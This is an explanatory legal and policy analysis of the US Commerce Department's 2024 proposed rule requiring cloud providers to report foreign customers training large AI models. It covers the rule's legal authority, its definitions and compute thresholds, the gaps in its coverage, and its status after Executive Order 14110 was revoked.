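# Reporting foreign customers who train large AI models on US clouds: the duty proposed by the Commerce Department in 2024

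## What Commerce proposed and whether it is in force

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring US cloud companies to report to it whenever they know that a foreign customer is using, or could end up using, their computers to train a large AI model with capabilities that could help in cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and describe the training. The companies would also have to collect the same reports from foreign firms that resell their computing. The duty is not in force because Commerce has not issued the final rule that would make it binding. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had instructed Commerce to create the duty.

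The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for Commerce, published the proposal as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of rules and notices. The proposal takes up 38 pages, and the training report (proposed section 7.308) fills less than two of them. Most of the rest concerns a separate duty to check who foreign cloud customers are. The two duties come from different executive orders, so the revocation affected one much more than the other.

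### Cloud rental, training and operations

Commerce used the industry's name for the relevant kind of cloud rental, infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The customer gets processing power, storage, networking or another basic computing resource, and can run software of its own choice on it, including an operating system or software for training AI models. The provider normally keeps control of the physical machines. The term covers part of a shared machine, a whole machine rented to one customer, and free trials. It doesn't cover webmail, because the vendor chooses the program.

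An AI model contains a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. In training, software sets the weights by running examples through the model, measuring the error in its output, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeating the process many times. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a much wider definition of a "training run", which would include every use of computers to make a model learn from data, whatever the method or scale. A student's weekend project would fit that definition, but a separate test of whether the model is large and capable enough to matter would keep it out of the reporting system.

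The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of operations, meaning single arithmetic steps such as one addition or one multiplication. Commerce would count both steps on whole numbers (integer operations) and steps on numbers with a fractional part (floating-point operations, or FLOP). A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second performs about 3.5 × 10^19 in a day, and ten thousand such chips perform about 3.5 × 10^25 in 100 days. A run like that occupies a large data center for months, so the data center's operator is an obvious party to ask about it.

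### The stated worry

Commerce started from an older problem, foreign hackers' use of rented American servers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, hackers have used these servers to steal trade secrets and sensitive data, to spy, and to target critical infrastructure. They then drop the server and move to another. Investigators with a subpoena find that the account is closed, or that it belonged to a foreign reseller who may never have recorded who the real user was.

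The passage ends with one sentence about AI. Commerce wrote that large computing clusters can now be rented and that foreign malicious actors "could use" them to train large models that assist or automate their attacks, so it wanted to know who was renting them for certain training runs. Commerce described the theft and espionage as things foreign actors had done, but the training of attack models as something they might do.

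The threat is also different. In the older cases, attackers launch the attack from the rented machine. In the new one, a customer uses the machine to make a tool, perhaps months before using it and perhaps for use from somewhere else. Knowing a customer's name helps an investigator after an attack, but a training report would have to be useful before one.

ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, complained in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that nearly a decade after the government first declared a cyber emergency, the public still knew little about the exact nature of the threat or how the new cloud rules would complement existing efforts. ITIF was criticizing the whole scheme, but the complaint seems to apply most strongly to the training report, because Commerce had no past cases to cite in its account of the threat. A fair reply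 is that a reporting duty is partly a way to find out whether the feared misuse is happening, though that justifies a duty that costs little more easily than an expensive one.

### The legal chain

The legal authority for the proposal comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president control many kinds of transactions in which foreigners have an interest after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. President Obama declared such an emergency over malicious cyber activities in April 2015. These emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them, and presidents have kept renewing this one. The latest extension, the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), runs through April 1, 2027.

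An emergency creates duties for cloud companies only if the president uses the emergency powers or delegates them to someone else. Two executive orders delegated them.

President Trump signed the first, Executive Order 13984, on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. It directed Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records on them. It also let Commerce restrict or ban accounts linked to foreign hacking, using powers the order calls "special measures". The order did not cover training AI models. Commerce asked the public for ideas in September 2021, received 21 comments, and published no proposal for more than two years.

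The second was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023. Section 4.2(c) instructed Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report when a foreign person deals with them to train a large AI model with potential capabilities for malicious cyber activity. Providers would also have to stop supplying any foreign reseller that did not pass on equivalent reports about its own customers. Commerce was to define the technical conditions that put a model in this class. Until it did, the threshold was more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above a set size. Section 4.2(d) added that foreign resellers must verify their customers' identities too.

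Commerce published its proposal on January 29, 2024, with comments due by April 29. The training report went from order to proposal in three months, while the identity checks took three years. The public comments of 2021 could not have helped with the training report, because Commerce had asked only about the earlier order. Section 7.308, as published in the Federal Register, can fairly be read as close to a first draft.

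### The customer identification program

Most of the proposal concerns identity checks, which the training report depends on. Each US cloud provider would have to write and run a customer identification program, a set of procedures for finding out whether a customer is foreign and, if so, who the customer really is. BIS pointed to similar "know your customer" requirements in other industries in its press release, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024). Banking is the most familiar example of an industry with such requirements.

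Before opening an account for a foreign customer, as the Bureau of Industry and Security set it out, the provider would collect:

- the customer's name and address
- the means and source of payment
- an email address and a telephone number
- the internet addresses from which the customer uses or administers the account

The provider would collect the same information about foreign individuals who own or control a corporate customer. It would then verify identities, through documents or other means, until it reasonably believed it knew who it was dealing with. Commerce did not include national identity numbers because it judged collecting them unnecessary and unduly burdensome. The provider would have to specify in its program when it would turn a customer away, allow limited use while checks continue, or close the account. It would keep records for two years after the account was closed or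 last used.

Each provider would certify its program to Commerce every year. It would also have to make sure its foreign resellers ran their own programs. If it knew that a reseller had not fixed a failing, it would have to drop that reseller within 30 days. Commerce expected to give companies up to a year after a final rule to comply.

The reporting and customer identification duties overlap. Most of the identity details in a training report are ones the identification program would already have gathered, so a provider with a working program would have much of the information it needed. The yearly certification would also have to describe the tools the provider uses to detect a reportable training run. A provider with a good enough program against abuse could ask Commerce to exempt it from the identification rules, sections 7.302 through 7.305, but it would still owe training reports under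 section 7.308. Those reports would have to include the same identity details that the exempt provider no longer had to collect. Commerce may have expected such a provider to know its customers anyway, but the proposed text does not settle the matter.

### What the revocation removed

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. The revocation withdrew the instruction to create the reporting duty, the interim threshold, and the instruction about resellers' identity checks. It did not relieve providers of any duty, because the rule had only been proposed. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, Trump directed agencies to review what they had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new AI policy.

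In the preamble to its proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security traced its authority to verify customers to Order 13984 and its authority to demand training reports to Order 14110. Trump himself issued Order 13984, and the revocation of Order 14110 did not affect it. The identity checks therefore still have a presidential order behind them, at least for direct customers of US providers, but the training report does not.

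Each part of the Code of Federal Regulations opens by citing the laws and orders it rests on. For part 7, which would contain the new rules, Commerce proposed to cite IEEPA, the National Emergencies Act, Order 13984, and Order 13873 (a 2019 order on foreign threats to the technology supply chain), but not Order 14110. This was probably an oversight, because the preamble expressly ties section 7.308 to section 4.2(c) of Order 14110, and the proposed statement of purpose names both Order 13984 and Order 14110. That makes the omission weak evidence that Commerce thought the training report didn't need the now-revoked Order 14110. In any case, an agency cannot give itself a power by leaving an order out of a citation.

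Order 13984 could not by itself support a standing duty to report large training runs by every foreign customer. Its recordkeeping provisions require providers to keep records of who their customers are, not to tell the government what those customers are computing. The special measures come a little closer, because they let Commerce put conditions on foreign accounts, which could conceivably include reporting large training runs. But Commerce would first have to find that a country had a significant number of people offering or using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or that a particular foreign person had a pattern of doing so. Each measure would expire after a year unless Commerce extended it. Such a measure might work against a known offender, but most of the foreign customers a standing duty would cover have done nothing wrong.

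IEEPA itself is more promising. Besides allowing the government to block and regulate transactions, it expressly authorizes the government to make any person keep records of the transactions it covers and report on them. A foreign company's contract for American computing looks like such a transaction, so requiring a report on training is close to what the statute's text plainly allows. One objection is that the 2015 emergency concerns cyberattacks, and training a model is not an attack. Commerce answered in the proposal that such a model could aid one, but that link is looser than the link between a hacker and a rented server. It is unclear whether a court would accept this answer, though it would have to accept less to uphold a reporting duty than to uphold a ban.

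IEEPA gives its powers to the president, and the Secretary of Commerce can use only those the president has delegated. Since January 2025, no order in force has mentioned training reports. The statute and the continuing emergency could probably support the duty, but only after a new order, which could be short and would not need a new emergency or an act of Congress. Without a new order, a final rule containing section 7.308 would invite the challenge that Commerce had acted on an instruction that no longer exists.

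### Where the rulemaking stands

Unfinished federal rules are listed in the Unified Agenda, a published list of the regulations that agencies are working on. Each rule has a stage and an identifying number, which for the Commerce proposal is RIN 0694-AJ35. Three of the stages cover active work. According to the Regulatory Information Service Center's *Introduction to the Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026), a rule goes under "long-term actions" if the agency expects no action on it for a year, and under "completed actions" if it is finished or withdrawn.

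The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 agenda lists BIS's three most important planned actions: a replacement for the Biden administration's rule on worldwide AI chip exports, a process for adding copper products to a tariff, and looser export controls on drones. The cloud proposal is not on the list. The document's paragraph on the technology supply-chain regulations, which the proposal would have extended, does not mention cloud customers.

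This is good evidence that Commerce is in no hurry to finish the rule, but weak evidence about the rule's formal status, because the statement covers only top priorities and agencies may issue rules that never appeared on the agenda. Commerce may be carrying RIN 0694-AJ35 as a long-term action, may have withdrawn it, or may have let it fall off the agenda. Only the rule's own agenda entry or a withdrawal notice would show which. None of these outcomes creates a duty for cloud providers to report.

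In July 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Redesignation of Regulations for Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services* (2024) moved the supply-chain regulations from part 7 to part 791. A revived rule would therefore at least need new section numbers, and "section 7.308" now refers only to the proposal.

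## Deciding whether a customer and a deal are covered

Only a US provider of IaaS would owe Commerce a training report, and only for a deal with a foreign person behind it. A cloud company would therefore have to establish its own status, its customer's status and the nature of the deal before asking how large the model was. All of these depend on who is a US person. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined the term to include:

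- any US citizen
- any lawful permanent resident of the United States
- any entity organized under the law of the United States or of a jurisdiction within it, including its foreign branches
- any person located in the United States

Everyone else is a foreign person. "Person" means a company or other organization as well as an individual.

### Which companies count as US providers

A US provider is any US person that offers any IaaS product. Resellers count, so a Texas company that rents servers from a larger cloud and rents them out again is also a provider. The machines can be anywhere, so a Virginia company that rents out a data center in Malaysia is still a US provider.

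The proposed duty would not cover a foreign subsidiary of a US cloud company. Commenters had told Commerce in 2021 that covering such subsidiaries would go beyond Executive Order 13984, and the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed in the preamble to the proposal. For example, if a US cloud company serves European customers through an Irish company it owns, the Irish company would not have to file its own reports, because it is organized under Irish law. An Irish branch of the US company, however, would still be part of a US person.

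The parent might still have a duty, depending on who owns the machines. If the parent owns them and the Irish company sells time on them, the Irish company looks like a foreign reseller, and the parent would have to collect training reports from it. If the Irish company owns the machines and they are in Ireland, it probably isn't reselling a US product, because Commerce defined a US product as one owned by a US person or operated on US territory. Commerce doesn't discuss either arrangement in the preamble. Two European customers could train the same model on identical machines, and Commerce might hear about only one of them because of how the cloud company divided its assets among its subsidiaries.

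Much of the industry's objection to the definition of IaaS has little bearing on training, because it concerns services such as domain name lookup, on which nobody can train a large model. Commerce wanted to include content delivery networks, proxy services and the services that translate domain names into internet addresses. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for hosting and cloud companies, replied that customers can't really run their own software on these. It also pointed out that Commerce's low estimate was 25 providers, while the closest census category holds more than 17,000 firms. That difference greatly affects the cost of identity checks.

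Managed platforms, where the cloud company supplies software tools along with the machines, matter more. The software trade group BSA (2024) asked Commerce to exclude any platform that customers use primarily for the provider's integrated tools, arguing that hackers have little use for predefined software. Under Commerce's wording, a platform is covered if the customer can run software of its choice, and a laboratory training a large model usually brings its own code. BSA's exclusion would be reasonable for a website builder, but a cloud company could also claim it for a platform built for training AI models, so Commerce would have needed to keep those platforms covered.

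### Which customers count as foreign

Under the definitions, citizens and permanent residents are US persons wherever they are, and anyone else is a US person while in the United States. An American citizen living in Shanghai is therefore a US person, and so is a foreign national working in California, whatever visa they hold. An engineer in California who rents a cluster for a personal project is a domestic customer. If the same engineer rents it for an employer in Seoul, the deal is on behalf of a foreign person, and the engineer's own status no longer determines whether it is covered.

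Commerce did not explain when providers should determine a customer's status, so it is unclear what a provider should do if a foreign engineer living in the United States moves home halfway through a training run. It also did not explain what "located" means for a company. A French laboratory with an office in San Francisco is organized under French law, but it could argue that it is also located in the United States.

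Whether a company is a US or foreign person usually depends on where it is incorporated. A foreign laboratory's Delaware subsidiary is therefore a US person, while an American laboratory's London subsidiary is a foreign person, even if Americans own all of it. A US cloud would have to report a large training run by the London company, but the Delaware company's status alone would not make its run reportable.

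Commerce tried to deal with foreign ownership by defining a beneficial owner as an individual who either exercises substantial control over the customer or owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. The Delaware company's foreign parent is not an individual, so the provider has to look at the people who own or control the parent. If one foreign founder owns 60 percent of the parent, and the parent owns the whole subsidiary, the founder qualifies. If thousands of shareholders own the parent, probably none of them reaches 25 percent, and five partners with 20 percent each don't reach it either.

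Commerce did not define the remaining criterion, substantial control. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification and AI-Related*, noted that Commerce had asked the public what the phrase should mean. A foreign chief executive who directs the subsidiary's work seems likely to meet it. An American manager in Delaware who takes instructions from a foreign board is a harder case, because the definition requires an individual and the board is a group.

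Even the 25 percent test is uncertain for indirect holdings. Suppose the founder owns 60 percent of the parent, but the parent owns only 40 percent of the Delaware company. Multiplying the shares gives the founder 24 percent, just under the threshold. If the founder is treated as controlling the parent's whole stake, the figure is 40 percent. The words "owns or controls" suggest the higher figure, but Commerce did not say how to calculate indirect holdings.

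A foreign beneficial owner does not make the Delaware company a foreign person. Commerce seems to have expected some reports about American customers, though, since providers would enter the name of the "foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner of the customer" on the report form. But the wording of section 7.308 would still require the provider to find that the deal was for or on behalf of a foreign person.

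To identify foreign customers, providers would have to check American ones too. The civil-liberties group CDT (2024) observed that a provider would have to ask each new customer for information to support any claim to be a US person. ITIF pointed out that foreigners could otherwise escape the rules by calling themselves American. BSA complained that providers would have to research the ownership of every customer, including publicly traded companies, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition said the proposal set no standard for when a provider had done enough.

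These objections are strong against identity checks on millions of small accounts but weaker against the training report, because a customer who wants thousands of chips for months will normally negotiate a contract, and the provider can ask about ownership then. Deception is a bigger problem, because state-backed hackers are among those best able to pass as US persons, according to the US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024). The people Commerce most wanted to find would therefore also be the most likely to look like US customers.

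### Which deals count

Commerce defined a transaction as any proposed or completed transfer of value, including exchanges for a good or service, mergers, acquisitions, takeovers and investments. Money need not change hands, so a US cloud provider that donates computing time to a foreign university has made a transaction. Because the definition covers proposed deals, a foreign laboratory that asks for a price has arguably proposed a transaction, even if it never signs a contract or trains a model.

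The definition also covers arrangements designed to evade section 7.307, which contains the special measures against accounts linked to hacking. Commerce did not add section 7.308, the training-report requirement, so the clause doesn't directly cover deals structured to avoid a report. The phrase "any transfer of value" would cover most of those deals anyway, but it doesn't help if the parties make it appear that no foreign person is involved.

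A transaction is covered if it is "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" and results or could result in the training of a reportable model. A deal that is not covered at first can become covered if a development or update in the arrangements means that it does or could result in such training.

Taken literally, this wording requires a US provider to report any covered transaction it knows of, even one it isn't a party to. That could include a rival's contract it had read about in the news. Commerce can't have wanted that. In the preamble, it described reports by providers that know they "will engage or have engaged in a transaction with a foreign person". Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements in Key Technology* (2024) likewise took the duty to concern deals between the provider and a foreign person. Order 14110 used similar language.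 But that reading gives less effect to the words "for, or on behalf of", because a provider may have no direct dealings with the foreigner for whom its American customer is acting.

SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, wanted Commerce to delete "for, or on behalf of" and "could." It argued that almost any purchase of computing could result in a large model, so providers would have to question nearly everyone. The knowledge requirement limits this danger, since the possibility that a customer might someday train a large model isn't knowledge that it is doing so. Deleting "could" would make the duty clearer but might delay reports until training was under way. Deleting "for, or on behalf of" would be more harmful, because a foreign laboratory could then avoid being reported by having an American company rent the machines.

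Commerce illustrated the definition with four examples.

In Example 1, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a model on a US provider's computers, and the planned model meets the technical conditions for reporting. This is the ordinary case, in which both the customer and the deal are clearly covered.

In Example 2, a US company buys a stake in a foreign company and pays partly in credits for using the US company's computing infrastructure. The US company has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a reportable model. The investment is a covered transaction, though the foreign company has not bought computing in the usual sense. Without this example, a cloud company might have argued that it was acting as an investor and had no customer to report.

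In Example 3, a US company agrees to train a model for a foreign client. The agreed specifications don't meet the conditions, but after training starts, the company changes the procedure or learns something new about the model's capabilities. The deal becomes a covered transaction because the company now has reason to believe that the model will qualify. The example goes slightly beyond the provision it illustrates, which refers to a development or update in "the arrangements". A longer run may well change the arrangements, but discovering that the model is better at hacking than expected does not, unless the parties change their plans as a result.

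Example 4 again has a US company training a model for a foreign client, but on machines housed in a third company's building. The US company doing the training must report. The building's owner apparently doesn't have to, presumably because it supplies space for the machines rather than computing services. This suggests a gap, because there might be no IaaS provider to report a foreign laboratory that bought its own chips, placed them in an American company's building and ran the training itself.

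### American companies that train models for foreign clients

It is also unclear whether the training company in Examples 3 and 4 counts as an IaaS provider. Section 7.308 puts the duty on US IaaS providers, but Commerce called the company only "a U.S. person". An IaaS provider offers computing on which the consumer can run software of its own choice. A client that orders a finished model doesn't run anything on the training company's machines, because the company writes the software, runs the training and delivers the weights.

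Under the definitions, a company that only trains models for clients is not an IaaS provider and would not have to report. A cloud company that offered custom training as a sideline would have to, since offering any IaaS product makes it a provider. Commerce may have had that kind of company in mind. If it meant to cover every American company that trains models for foreigners, the examples would not be enough, because an example can't extend a duty to companies that the main provision leaves out. Section 4.2(c) of Order 14110 would not have extended the duty either, since it too called for reports on foreign customers only from IaaS providers.

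A contractor using rented machines might count as a reseller, and so as a provider. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked Commerce to rule this out for companies that buy server capacity to build their own products, such as an online application where users can upload documents but not software. The request makes sense, since otherwise thousands of ordinary software companies might count as cloud providers. Granting it would also confirm that a training contractor is outside the duty.

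If the contractor rents its machines, however, the cloud company that supplies them is certainly a provider. The rental is also "for" the foreign client in a natural sense. Both parties to the rental are American, and the Coalition doubted that IEEPA lets Commerce regulate transactions entirely between US persons. That objection seems weaker here than for identity checks on ordinary American customers, because a foreign client has an interest in the training. But another part of the proposal might exempt the cloud company from reporting.

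### Accounts with only American owners

Under section 7.302(d)(1)(i), if a provider determines that a customer and all of its beneficial owners are US persons, the whole subpart, including the reporting duty in section 7.308, stops applying to an account "opened for use by that U.S. person". An American contractor with American owners could therefore train a model for a foreign laboratory on a rented cluster, and the cloud company could argue that the account was exempt even if it knew about the laboratory.

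The Delaware subsidiary could benefit in the same way. If an American citizen runs it and thousands of people own its foreign parent, the subsidiary may have no foreign beneficial owner. The provider would then treat the account as wholly domestic, even though the subsidiary was training a model on its parent's behalf.

There are reasonable arguments that the training report is still required. An account that the subsidiary opens for its parent to use isn't really "for use by" the subsidiary. The preamble also describes the relief for American customers as relief from identity verification. The law firm Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes it the same way and adds that the relief ends if the account gains a foreign beneficial owner or the customer resells part of it to a foreign person.

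The arguments for the provider look stronger. Section 7.302(d)(2)(iv) repeats the release without the words about use, and frees the account from every other regulation in the subpart once the provider has verified that the customer and all beneficial owners are US persons. Commerce also preserved the training report explicitly in section 7.306, on exemptions, which lets the Secretary of Commerce waive the subpart's requirements "except §§ 7.308 and 7.309". Section 7.302 has no such exception, and a court asked to uphold a penalty would probably hesitate to add one.

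On that reading, "on behalf of" would still cover an American company with a foreign beneficial owner and a foreign customer acting for another foreigner, but not an American-owned front company, which is the easiest way to hide a foreign laboratory. Commerce could have closed this gap by copying the exception from section 7.306 into section 7.302.

### Customers from allied countries

The duty would cover foreign persons from every country. A provider would have to report a Canadian university or a Japanese carmaker on the same terms as a Russian or Chinese company training the same model. Commerce took this broad scope from Executive Order 14110, which referred to "a foreign person" without naming any countries.

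Many commenters objected. In a joint letter, CCIA (2024) and other technology trade groups asked Commerce to consider limiting the training reports to countries of concern, to avoid undermining relationships with allies that rely on American clouds. SIIA noted that the definition includes people who pose no security risk, so providers would have to demand confidential information from ordinary business customers. ITIF expected the European Union to act against the identity checks and feared that allied governments would treat the training reports as a reason to favor their own cloud companies. CTA (2024), which represents consumer technology companies, warned that the reports could disrupt efforts to agree on international standards for managing AI risk.

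Other critics wanted allies to take part. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology supported the identity checks but advised Commerce not to require the training reports until it had persuaded allies to adopt complementary rules, partly out of concern that developers would otherwise move to non-US clouds. BSA proposed that developers report their computing to their home governments, which would share the information with one another. It also suggested excluding lower-risk government customers.

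Limiting the duty to countries of concern would fit the stated threat better, since Commerce was worried about malicious foreign actors and most allied companies are not malicious. But a Chinese laboratory can set up a company in Singapore, so a provider applying a country list would have to find out who was behind each foreign company. It would use the same beneficial owner test that a widely held parent can already avoid. Universal coverage makes that inquiry unnecessary for any company organized abroad. This is a good reason to tell Commerce that a foreign company is training a large model, but a weaker reason to question an allied company about its past security breaches, as the full report would require. BSA's plan would reduce the friction, but only with governments that had a reporting system and were willing to share what it collected.

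Under the proposed rule, the Secretary of Commerce could exempt a whole type of account or customer from the identity checks, but not from the training reports. Commerce probably had little choice, because the two executive orders let it grant exemptions only from the identity checks. Exempting customers in allied countries, such as Canadian universities, from the training reports would have required changing the rule itself.

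An exempt provider would also have trouble using the release for American accounts, because that release depends on the checks in section 7.302, which the provider would no longer have to perform. To file its training reports, it would need another way to find out which of its largest customers were foreign.

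## Deciding whether a model is large enough to report

A provider that finds a foreign person behind a deal must then decide whether the deal could produce a reportable model, meaning a large one with capabilities that could help in cyberattacks. The proposed rule does not specify how much computing makes a model large, because Commerce planned to publish that later. In the meantime, Executive Order 14110 supplied a threshold of 10^26 operations, but its condition on the machines used would have exempted many training runs above that.

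### The definition

The Bureau of Industry and Security defined a reportable model in two sentences of section 7.301. The first covers a model that has "the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model" or other "technical parameters of concern", and that also has capabilities that could aid or automate part of a cyberattack. The second covers any model that meets technical conditions that Commerce would publish later in "interpretive rules".

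Commerce took the term "dual-use foundation model" from Order 14110. Such a model:

- learns from broad data, generally by predicting parts of the data itself instead of relying on labels that people have added
- contains at least tens of billions of parameters (for practical purposes, weights)
- is useful in a wide range of contexts
- performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety

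Such tasks include automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets, and making it much easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon. A model qualifies even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses.

It's unclear which of these features are "technical conditions". The number of parameters surely is one, but skill at a dangerous task is not obviously technical in the same sense. Order 14110 uses the phrase for the computing thresholds at which AI developers had to report their own models. Commerce did not explain what it meant, but it may have meant that a model large enough for its developer to report would also be large enough for a cloud provider to report.

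Commerce did not define "technical parameters of concern" either. BSA called the phrase imprecise and said Commerce had not shown that a model's number of parameters is the right measure of its risk. Commerce presumably included the phrase so it could cover a smaller or more specialized model that turned out to be good at hacking. That is a sensible aim, but a provider couldn't act on the phrase until Commerce named the parameters.

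The capability requirement would exclude very few language models. Commerce listed seven examples of relevant capabilities:

- social engineering (tricking people into giving up passwords, money or access)
- discovering vulnerabilities
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working
- data poisoning, or corrupting the data from which another AI model learns
- choosing and ranking targets
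- producing or spreading disinformation or misinformation
- remotely controlling machines that an attacker has already broken into

To qualify, a model needs only one capability that "could" aid "aspects" of an attack. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024) judged that any model able to write computer code would qualify, which includes most recent language models. A model that can write a convincing email would probably qualify too, but a weather-forecasting model might not, however large. The law firm Morrison Foerster warned in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that, without narrow technical parameters, the definition could cover every sufficiently large model.

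A stricter capability test would be hard to apply before training, because the capabilities would not exist yet. Feldgoise and Dohmen imagined a developer training a model in several rounds, each using more computing than the threshold. The model might show nothing worrying after the first round but have dangerous capabilities by the last. They added that developers often understand such capabilities only after extensive testing by people trying to misuse the model, and sometimes only after its release has caused harm. A customer can at least estimate the size of a run before starting it, though size may not be a good guide to hacking ability.

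The two sentences of the definition also leave it unclear whether a model could be reportable without meeting the technical conditions that Commerce would publish later. Commerce wrote that a model is reportable "if" it meets them, rather than "only if", which would have settled the question. A cautious provider might therefore think it had to assess the capabilities of any large model, even one below the published threshold. In the preamble, though, Commerce called its future determination a binding interpretation of what constitutes a reportable model, which suggests that a model below the threshold would be exempt. The law firm DWT (2024) described the conditions the same way.

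### Disinformation

Disinformation does not fit well with the rest of the list. Commerce defined malicious cyber-enabled activities as ones that seek to compromise or impair the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems, networks or the information on them. That covers breaking into a newspaper's website to plant a false story, but not posting the same story from an ordinary social media account.

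Commerce could answer that it listed disinformation only as a possible part of a cyberattack, such as when hackers publish stolen emails alongside forged ones. That reading makes the two definitions consistent, but a provider would have trouble applying it, because a model that can forge emails for a cyberattack can also write disinformation that has nothing to do with one.

Removing disinformation from the list would probably change very little about which models are reportable, because a model that can write false news or imitate a politician's voice can also write a fraudulent email or imitate a company's finance director. The stronger reason to remove it is that the proposed duty rests on a national emergency over cyberattacks, and including false statements that involve no attack would give a legal challenger an easy example of Commerce going beyond that emergency.

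### The number Commerce left for later

The only figure for size in the proposed definitions is the "tens of billions" of parameters in a dual-use foundation model. Commerce wrote in the preamble that the technical conditions "may include" a threshold for the computing used in a model's initial, general training (pre-training), but it did not propose one.

Commerce does not appear to have issued an interpretive rule supplying one. Such a rule would have had no practical effect anyway, because section 7.301, the regulation it would have interpreted, never became law.

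Several critics wanted a computing threshold. BSA recommended one such as the 10^26 operations in Order 14110, but acknowledged that any threshold would cover some harmless work and miss some powerful small models. SIIA asked for specific technical criteria that providers can observe. CTA argued that the only such criteria were the amount of computing and the type of infrastructure, though it wanted more consultation before Commerce chose any conditions. Feldgoise and Dohmen recommended a threshold that Commerce would adjust over time. They warned that a threshold set too low would produce more reports than officials could review, and one set too high would miss smaller models with worrying capabilities.

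### The interim threshold

Section 4.2(c)(iii) of Order 14110, as published in the Federal Register (2023), set out the interim threshold in full. A model qualified if it required more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and its developer trained it on a computing cluster with a set of machines that:

- are all in one data center
- have network connections of over 100 gigabits per second, either directly to one another or through other machines in the set
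- have a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI

Read literally, the last condition covers only clusters with exactly that capacity, but the order must mean at least that much. The network speed requirement would rarely matter, since clusters built to train the largest models normally have much faster connections.

Under Section 4.2(c), a model must meet both the computation threshold and the cluster threshold, so a model that needs ten times the required computation would not qualify if its developer trained it on a cluster that was too small. Section 4.2(b), which set the interim thresholds for other reports to the government, applied the two tests separately. A developer had to report a model trained with more than 10^26 operations whatever machines it used, and a company had to report a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second even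 if nobody had trained a large model on it. Section 4.2(b) also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data such as DNA. Section 4.2(c) has no equivalent, presumably because it concerns cyberattacks.

As a result, a US developer could have to report its own model to the government while a cloud provider would not have to report a foreign customer's identical training run. This is odd, because Commerce justified the cloud providers' duty by citing the danger of foreign misuse.

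The cluster condition's one real advantage is that a provider with no data center large enough to meet it could ignore the training reports without asking customers about their models. Most small hosting companies would be in this position. But they could also ignore the reports under the 10^26 limit alone, as long as they could rule out that much computing from the size of their business.

### How many chips the threshold means

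For a typical language model, the number of operations in training is roughly:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce the model's output, and about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust them. Training a model with one trillion parameters therefore reaches 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

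By this formula, a model can have the "tens of billions" of parameters in the definition of a dual-use foundation model and still take far fewer operations to train than the order's threshold of 10^26. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fiftieth of the threshold. Its developer would have to train it on more than 800 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

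Many large models also use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is 6 percent of the number needed to qualify.

A provider is more likely to estimate the total from its hardware:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

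Chips run below their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data and for one another, and utilization is the share of the peak that they achieve. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. A cluster needs about 101,000 H100s to reach the order's 10^20 operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, it would perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reach a total of 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

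A smaller cluster can do the same training, but it takes longer. The table below assumes 16-bit training at 40 percent utilization.

| H100 chips | Days to reach 10^26 operations | Peak per second, 16-bit | Peak per second, 8-bit | Large enough cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101,000 | 29 | 1.0 × 10^20 | 2.0 × 10^20 | Yes |
| 60,000 | 49 | 5.9 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^20 | Only at the 8-bit speed |
| 30,000 | 97 | 3.0 × 10^19 | 5.9 × 10^19 | No |
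| 10,000 | 292 | 9.9 × 10^18 | 2.0 × 10^19 | No |

A foreign laboratory could therefore rent 30,000 H100s for four months and exceed 10^26 operations without being reportable under the interim threshold. Its model would be no less capable than one trained in a month on 101,000 chips. The cluster condition mostly separates customers by how quickly they want the model, and a customer's willingness to wait a little over two months longer for the same computation seems a poor reason to think it harmless.

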